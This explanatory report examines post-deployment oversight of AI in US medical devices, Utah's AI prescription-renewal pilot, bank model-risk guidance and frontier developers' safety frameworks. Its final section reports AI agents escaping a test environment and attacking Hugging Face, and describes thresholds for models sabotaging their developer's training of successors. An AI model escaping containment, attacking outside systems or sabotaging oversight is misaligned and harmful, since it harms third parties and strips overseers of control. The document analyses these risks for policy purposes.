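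The number of test images can decide whether an update passes. If a version detects a share *p* of *n* collapsed lungs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A version that finds 184 out of 200 has a measured sensitivity of 92%, but the interval runs from about 88% to 96%, so the company has not shown that the true sensitivity exceeds 90%. If the version finds 736 out of 800, the measured sensitivity is still 92%, but the interval starts just above 90% and the version passes.

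If the company retrains the model for a third scanner brand and the new version passes every test, it can release the update without asking FDA again. If the new version detects only 88% of collapsed lungs, the company can't release it under the plan, even though the plan covers that type of change.

Later, the company wants to offer the software for children. This requires a new submission even if the model detects 97% of collapsed lungs in the company's own tests, because FDA cleared the device for adults and the plan didn't include children. FDA would want to examine how the company chose the children for its tests and whether the model's errors are more dangerous for children than for adults.

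Such a plan covers only changes the maker chooses to make, so a gradual shift in a hospital's patient population does not necessarily lead to a new test.

### Monitoring and recalls

FDA's advice on what makers should do after release is less settled. In January 2025, FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to maintenance and on the documents makers should submit. The guidance is not yet final, and FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, for guidance it intends to publish as resources permit. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which signs of decline should prompt a response. That request created no new duties for makers.

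The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by 10 February 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy. This total includes devices with and without a change control plan, so it doesn't measure how widely makers have adopted the plans.

Recalls give some idea of how often devices go wrong. In the US, a recall can mean repairing a device in place, such as with a software patch, or removing it from the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Makers had recalled 40 of them, in 113 recalls, mostly because of software problems.

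*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

These findings suggest that the first year deserves especially close monitoring, though the early timing of recalls partly reflects the sample, since a device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the researchers looked. Like incident reports, recalls leave out faults that nobody notices, such as a model missing slightly more tumours each year.

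### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that uses data in the record to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review and with little independent evidence of its accuracy.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The study compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

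The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It detected only 33% of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it 63% of the time. Random scores would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

The researchers also measured how often an alert could have given doctors new information. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to thousands of alerts to help these patients.

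The hospital's committee for clinical AI had already deactivated the model in April 2020, before this study appeared. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report that the model began to raise spurious alerts that spring, when COVID-19 changed who was in the hospital. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus, so a fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than before.

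Another study of the model, by Wong and colleagues in 2021, found a similar problem at 24 hospitals. In the weeks after they cancelled elective surgery, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Any hospital that tracked this ratio could have noticed the change within days, long before it could confirm which patients had sepsis.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. Casey Ross reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Local training should help the model fit each hospital's patients. But hospitals may then be running different versions, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model will work well at another.

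A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), found another weakness in the original model after examining about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. Across the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that monitors accuracy over the whole stay could therefore think the alerts are useful when most come too late.

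Monitoring such tools is mainly the hospitals' job, and many do not do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, most often from their health record supplier. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. A university hospital with its own AI committee could recognise the problem in 2020, but a small hospital with the same software may have nobody assigned to monitor it.

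### When a clinician must be able to check the output

Since 2016, US federal law has excluded some software that supports health professionals' decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also give its recommendations to a professional who can independently review the basis for them, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

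A program that suggests a blood pressure drug and shows the guideline and patient details behind the suggestion could meet this test. A program that shows a risk score of 7 without explaining it probably could not, because a nurse cannot reconstruct the score. FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption gives software that warns of sepsis as an example of a regulated device.

FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version had excluded software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Developers therefore don't have to add poor alternatives just to make a list. But a doctor who sees a single answer has less reason to stop and compare, and the test requires only that she be able to review the reasoning,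 so nobody has to show that she does.

FDA also authorises some devices to give a result without a specialist's review. The best-known, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. FDA authorised it in 2018 for use in primary care, where staff take the photographs and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye doctor.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 91% of those without it. An eye doctor examines anyone the software refers and can correct a false alarm, but a patient it wrongly clears may have to wait until the next screening.

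The maker had to support this independence with a trial in the clinics where staff would use the device. Software under the exemption needs no such evidence, because its main safeguard is the professional's ability to catch its errors.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In 2026 Utah began testing whether an AI system could do a common medical task without that safeguard. Patients use a chatbot from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The terms of the test are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". State regulators agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months.

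A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review.

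The original agreement reduced human review in three phases. A doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The document lists how often doctors and the AI agree as a benchmark, but does not set the rate that Doctronic must reach.

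The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, although the signed agreement counted patients across the whole list.

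The change matters because the list had about 190 drugs, so under the original rule doctors might have reviewed only one or two renewals of a typical drug before the system acted alone. Even 250 reviews without a serious error are weak evidence that such errors are rare. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250 reviews, and 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

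Counting prescriptions by group improves the evidence for common drugs much more than for rare ones. If the groups follow the classes on Doctronic's list, 250 heart and blood pressure prescriptions could include 100 for one popular pill and none for a riskier drug in the same class.

Monthly sampling has a similar weakness. If the system issues 2,000 renewals in a month and two are seriously wrong, doctors who review a random 5% have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 19%. Sampling can show that the system is making many more mistakes than before, but it will miss most individual errors.

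### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. At those rates, for every 1,000 requests, the doctor would accept about 655 recommended renewals and question about 65.

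A second doctor then reviewed the questioned cases. Counting renewals that either doctor considered appropriate raises the agreement rate to 97%, leaving about 22 doubtful renewals per 1,000 requests. But this method could only raise the rate, because the second doctor did not recheck renewals the first had accepted. The 91% figure therefore better reflects how one doctor judged the system, although some of the disagreement comes from ordinary differences between doctors. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, State of Utah officials report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

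Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state office welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications.

If Doctronic lowers the threshold for approval after the first phase, that would be the kind of change FDA's plans are designed to control. The 250 reviewed prescriptions would then be evidence only about the older, more cautious version. The agreement has no rule that restarts the count when the company changes its software.

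The American College of Physicians (2026) objects that agreement between doctors and the AI does not by itself show that the AI can safely act alone. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems, and warns of automation bias among reviewers. The objection is strong here because the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a recent fall, a doctor reading the transcript may not know to ask either, and both would approve a blood thinner that has become dangerous.

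Evidence of harm is also limited so far. After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. A doctor approves every renewal during the first phase, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safely the system would work alone.

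### Objections and changes to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. This answers the objection only for the first phase, and the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase.

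Two weeks later, the office published a reassessment, *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compared the prescription database with a patient's full health record. The database records which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent blood test showing kidney damage or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that this missing information matters most for chronic diseases, the conditions the pilot covers.

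The office still decided against requiring access to the full record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the patients who need the service most. The office also noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that the list already left out drugs needing routine laboratory tests. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and record their reasons if they decline.

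The office wanted stricter limits for some drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients on those drugs would also need recent laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. The office has since removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

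These changes came largely from doctors' public criticism and expert advice. None of the published performance figures had crossed a threshold, and an average across all drugs would hardly have shown errors with flecainide, because few patients take it.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello criticised the limited evidence before launch, the lack of a plan for independent evaluation and Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability. The office later found that the terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and proposed lifting the cap for prescription renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and it has started an independent evaluation.

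Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he did not consider prescription renewals a particularly risky task. Delays can also cause harm, because patients who run out of medicine can become ill while waiting for an appointment. The pilot has not yet measured whether it reduces that harm, so nobody can weigh the benefit against the risk with much confidence.

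In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office. The state has approved other pilots, including one in which an AI system diagnoses mild acne and recommends treatment. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

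FDA's role in regulating Doctronic's system remains unresolved. Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought FDA's permission. The federal exemption for decision support would fit poorly once the system acts alone, because no professional would review its reasoning before the patient gets the drug. However, FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic therefore deals with a state office over its updates, whereas the maker of the X-ray device needs FDA's agreement before it can retrain its model for a new scanner.

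## Bank models under US supervisors

A US bank can usually retrain the model that scores its loan applicants without asking a regulator. Three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is responsible for national banks. Their examiners check how each bank manages its models, often long after staff have started using them. The bank's policies therefore mostly determine when a model is reviewed and how thoroughly. For fifteen years, banks based those policies on one piece of guidance.

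### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued that guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. It covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, such as a credit score or a forecast of losses in a recession.

The agencies expected a bank to validate a model before using it, by having people who had not built the model check its theory, data and test results. The bank then had to monitor the model and compare its outputs with what happened. For example, if a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default within two years, the bank would count the defaults after two years. The agencies also expected the bank to review every model at least once a year.

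This annual review could be fairly light. The bank had to decide whether the model still worked as intended and whether the earlier validation was still sufficient, and it could simply confirm both. In 2025, the OCC told community banks, which are mostly small local lenders, that the guidance did not require a full validation every year; some people had evidently thought it did. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the agency also promised that examiners would not criticise such a bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided its approach suited its risks.

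The best-known idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. For example, a bank's mortgage team might build a model on data from years when house prices only rose. Someone on the team may see the problem but keep quiet because her bonus depends on the number of loans. An outside consultant has no such motive, but the bank may ignore his report. The challenge is effective only if the reviewer understands the model, gains nothing from approving it, and has enough standing to stop the bank from using it. Such a reviewer provides human oversight of the whole model, even if she never sees individual loan applications.

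### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They kept validation, monitoring, the comparison with outcomes and effective challenge, but let banks vary the amount of work much more from model to model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this as a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

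How much scrutiny a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which the bank judges from the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks. A simple formula that prices $40 billion of mortgages can therefore need more scrutiny than a neural network that selects which customers receive a leaflet. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it.

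For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than keep the model on a list, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. The last task is easy to neglect. Suppose a bank tries out a scoring model on $5 million of small-business loans and rates it immaterial. Two years later, the bank uses the same model for $900 million of loans. The model's error rate has not changed, but a mistake could now cost 180 times as much. Nobody will notice this unless someone compares the current portfolio with the one used for the rating. The agencies also advise banks to consider further analysis before they extend a model beyond its original use.

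SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval for reviews. The timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the available data. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier. For example, if unemployment jumps and its loan-loss model stops working, the bank might not want to wait three months for its validators to check a new one. It should then give more attention to the new model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and choose suitable controls, such as closer monitoring or limits on its use. The exception is sensible, but the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary model that seems to work could stay in use unvalidated for years.

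The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore has to connect it to a legal breach or a danger to the bank.

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was not formally binding either. But American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that it was legally a rule despite its label. According to the article, examiners will probably keep asking banks questions regardless of what the new guidance leaves out.

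SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model's wrongful refusal of a loan falls under this definition if it costs someone money, for instance because the applicant sues the bank. Other laws determine whether the applicant has a right to a human decision.

### Should every model have a review date?

The American Bankers Association, an industry group, welcomed the new guidance because it leaves room for responsible innovation. The better argument for flexible review intervals is that they let a bank focus its effort where the risk is greatest. Suppose a bank has 400 models and its validators have 32,000 working hours a year. If every model gets the same annual review, each gets 80 hours. If the bank instead spends half the hours on its 40 most material models, each of those gets 400 hours and the other 360 get about 44 each. This is a better use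 of time if most of the possible losses come from those 40 models. Some models, such as a fraud model that the bank retrains every week, also need attention more than once a year.

The argument against letting banks choose their own review intervals is that without a fixed date, nothing forces a bank to carry out a review it has neglected. A manager with too few validators can postpone a review quarter by quarter without ever deciding to cancel it. The people who know that a model's use has grown are often the sales staff who benefit from the growth, so they have little reason to ask for a review. A fixed interval also helps examiners, who can ask when the last review took place. Without one, an examiner has to argue that the bank's chosen interval is unreasonable for that model, which takes more time and expertise.

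A bank also bases its review interval on a materiality rating, which can go out of date. The bank in the earlier example would have reviewed its small-business model rarely because the model was immaterial, and it would have needed a review to discover that the model had become material.

The two positions can be reconciled, because a yearly check need not be a full validation. The bank could set the interval for validation by materiality and still have someone confirm once a year that each model's use, size and performance match its rating. Checking the 360 less material models at two hours each would take 720 hours, or just over 2% of the validators' time. SR 26-2 allows this but does not require it.

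### The population stability index

Measurements can also prompt a review between scheduled ones. Many lenders watch for drift with the population stability index, which compares the scores of current applicants with those of the people whose data the bank used to build the model. The analyst divides the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

where *eᵢ* is the expected share of people in band *i*, *aᵢ* is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender uses three bands:

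| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.0077 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | about 0.10 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another. The logarithm gives more weight to changes that are large relative to the band's original size. The high-risk band grew from 20% to 30% and contributed about 0.04. Growth from 2% to 12%, also ten percentage points, would have contributed about 0.18.

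By custom, lenders treat an index below 0.10 as a sign of stability. Between 0.10 and 0.25, they look for the cause of the change, and above 0.25 they consider revalidating or rebuilding the model. The index for the lender in the table is just over 0.10, so an analyst should find out why more high-risk people are applying. Perhaps a competitor has tightened its rules, or a new advertising campaign has reached people with more debt.

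These thresholds are rules of thumb, and an analyst's choices can decide which side of them a result falls on. If the lender merged its medium-risk and high-risk bands, the index would fall to 0.093 for the same applicants, and nobody would have to investigate. The number of applicants also affects the index. With ten bands and 100 applicants in a month, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 0.09, compared with about 0.001 for 10,000 applicants. A small lender that checks every month will therefore get many false alarms, while a large one may dismiss a real change because the index is only 0.08.

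The index cannot show whether the predictions have become worse, because its formula does not include outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of low-risk borrowers will default, 5% of medium-risk borrowers and 12% of high-risk borrowers. It would then predict 49 defaults per 1,000 borrowers with the original mix and about 60 with the new one. If each group defaults at its predicted rate, the model is as accurate as before. The lender has riskier customers and may want to lend less, but it has no reason to rebuild the model.

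Now suppose the mix stays at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a recession doubles the default rate in every band. The index is zero, but 98 of every 1,000 borrowers default instead of 49. The lender can discover this only by comparing predictions with outcomes, which SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis. If errors persist beyond the lender's own performance thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It can get an earlier warning by counting the new borrowers who miss one of their first few payments.

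A high index is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but a model with a low index may still need investigating. The index is also of little use for customer-service chatbots, because they produce text instead of scores that an analyst can sort into bands.

### A framework for "Super Intelligence"

SR 26-2 does not cover such chatbots. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks have to choose suitable controls for them under their existing risk management. The American Banker article supports dropping a framework that fitted language models badly, but calls doing so without a replacement risky.

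In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the agencies said they would "in the near future" request information on model risk and banks' use of AI. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already discussing AI in every routine examination. Examiners asked how banks organised human review, what technical limits they placed on their models, and whether they could shut a system down in an emergency. The agencies treated this mainly as fact-finding and did not prescribe particular practices.

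The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework the agency gave its examiners on 4 November, covers part of what SR 26-2 left out. It is separate from the promised request for information, which was to come from all three agencies. The title follows a September 2026 executive order, and the term covers everything that federal law defines as AI, which can include a credit score based on machine learning. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and applies SR 26-2's principles to the rest. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

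The framework gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when a material change occurs. The factors include the consequences of an error, how easily the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, how well staff can explain the output, and what the system has permission to do.

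Permissions matter because they can change while the model stays the same. For example, a bank might start by having an AI agent draft replies to card payment disputes, with an employee deciding whether to send them. The bank then lets the agent refund up to $200 by itself, and later up to $5,000. A test of the model's accuracy would show no change, but the bank has given the agent more of the decision, which is one of the OCC's grounds for rating a use as riskier. Each new limit should therefore lead to a new assessment.

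The OCC also lists the degree of human oversight as a possible basis for the rating, which could lead a bank into circular reasoning. If the bank gives the agent a low rating because an employee approves every refund, it might later cite that rating as a reason to have employees check fewer of them. It can avoid this by rating the use as if nobody checked the agent's work, then deciding how much checking the risk requires.

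### When the OCC suggests a human in the loop

Where a failure would be more serious, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy as well as closer human oversight. But when volume is high, it can be impractical for people to approve everything. Suppose an AI agent releases 200,000 customer payments a day. If a person needed one minute to approve each payment, the bank would need more than 400 full-time staff. It could instead require human approval only for the largest payments. If 400 payments a day exceed $50,000 and each takes three minutes to check, this requires 20 hours of work a day, or about three employees.

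For the remaining payments, the bank could put a human on the loop. But some payments become final within seconds, so the person watching can't stop them individually. She can only suspend the agent once she notices a problem. The agent releases about 140 payments a minute, so if she needs ten minutes to notice and act, about 1,400 payments will have gone out. If the agent needs approval for any payment above $500, the most the bank can lose in those ten minutes is about $700,000. With a $50,000 limit, it is about $70 million. Whether a human on the loop is enough therefore depends as much on the payment limit as on how alert she is.

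The bank also needs to know that it can manage without the agent. For more consequential or autonomous uses, the framework suggests that a bank document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and recover. In this example, the bank could switch the agent off on a quiet morning and see whether staff can still process urgent payments. If they can't, the person on the loop may hesitate to use her authority to suspend the agent when she needs to.

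### Monitoring and testing

The OCC suggests that banks adapt their metrics, alarm thresholds and rules for reporting problems to each use's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and pace of change. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month with 99.9% accuracy still gives 100 wrong answers. Most may be about opening hours, but one may advise a customer to share a password with a fraudster. If the chatbot gave five such answers the next month, its average accuracy would hardly change, so the bank needs a separate alarm for them.

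A bank may vary the scope, frequency and independence of its testing with the materiality of the system's use. For model risk management, it may also consider how quickly the system changes and whether it relies on a model that an outside supplier keeps updating. A flexible review schedule can therefore lead to more frequent reviews than an annual one.

After a material change, a bank may also revise its record of the system's purpose, which data it can use, what it may do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may reassess privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. These triggers are broader than a test of the model's accuracy and would cover the refund agent's new limits, even though its software did not change.

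### How much force the framework has

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, and that the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. This is why "may" and "could" appear throughout the framework. Examiners are supposed to adapt their work to the materiality of each use. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so an AI system that makes bad loans should be examined as a credit risk.

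The OCC's regulations also bar examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, but examiners may cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. A rule that the OCC and the FDIC completed in 2026 makes formal criticism even harder and leaves banks more responsible for managing their own risks, as Sanneh reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026).

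The framework will probably still influence banks. A compliance officer who knows what an examiner may ask is likely to prepare an answer, and may discover while doing so that nobody has tested the emergency shutdown. The framework's main weakness is that a bank with a poor answer may face no consequences until the problem is serious enough to break a law or threaten the bank's soundness. A reasonable argument for starting with flexible advice is that detailed rules written for AI agents today might not fit next year's systems. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly in response to feedback and changes in the technology.

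### The state examiners' guide

The OCC's framework is for examiners of national banks, which include the country's largest. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them much smaller. Their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own guide to inspecting AI in September 2026. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC also combines risk tiers with examiner discretion.

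The guide could matter more than the OCC's, because most state-supervised banks have less than $30 billion in assets, the level above which SR 26-2 is most relevant. A small bank is also likely to buy its AI from a supplier, which may refuse to share the code, data or method. SR 26-2 still advises banks to understand such a model's design and to check whether the model remains accurate and suitable. An examiner can quickly find out whether anyone at the bank has read the supplier's latest test results and list of updates by asking to see them.

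Federal law normally requires supervisors to examine every bank at least once every 12 to 18 months. Examiners have time to check only some of a bank's models, and they may choose the wrong ones. But if they ask at each visit when the bank last reviewed a model, the bank has a date to prepare for, even though SR 26-2 no longer sets one.

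## Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

Many of the chatbots and AI agents that banks, hospitals and employers use run on general-purpose models from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are called frontier developers because they build the most capable models. They have to consider much larger harms than a bad loan or a missed diagnosis, including some that would be irreversible. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid, or it might sabotage its own developer's work.

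A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and reducing such risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

### How a threshold leads to safeguards

Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists other shared features, including conditions for halting development when safeguards aren't ready and a timetable for repeating tests, sometimes after deployment.

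The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI first applied the stricter rule in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical if it finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writes working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.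 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, it could have kept developing Astra under the weaker rules for another 25 days.

OpenAI had also become more cautious because its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

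The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how Anthropic trains their successors. Anthropic would consider the fourth crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

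"Double" here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in one year. The threshold is hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI. In July, Anthropic decided that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

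The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests with alarm thresholds below those levels, so that it has time to prepare safeguards.

### What leads to a new assessment

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that reassesses all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The report must describe the residual risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report.

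Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Both triggers concern new models, so if somebody finds a way around an old model's safeguards in the week after a Risk Report, the public may wait almost six months for Anthropic's revised view of the risk. The company does look for such attacks continuously, partly by paying outsiders who find them.

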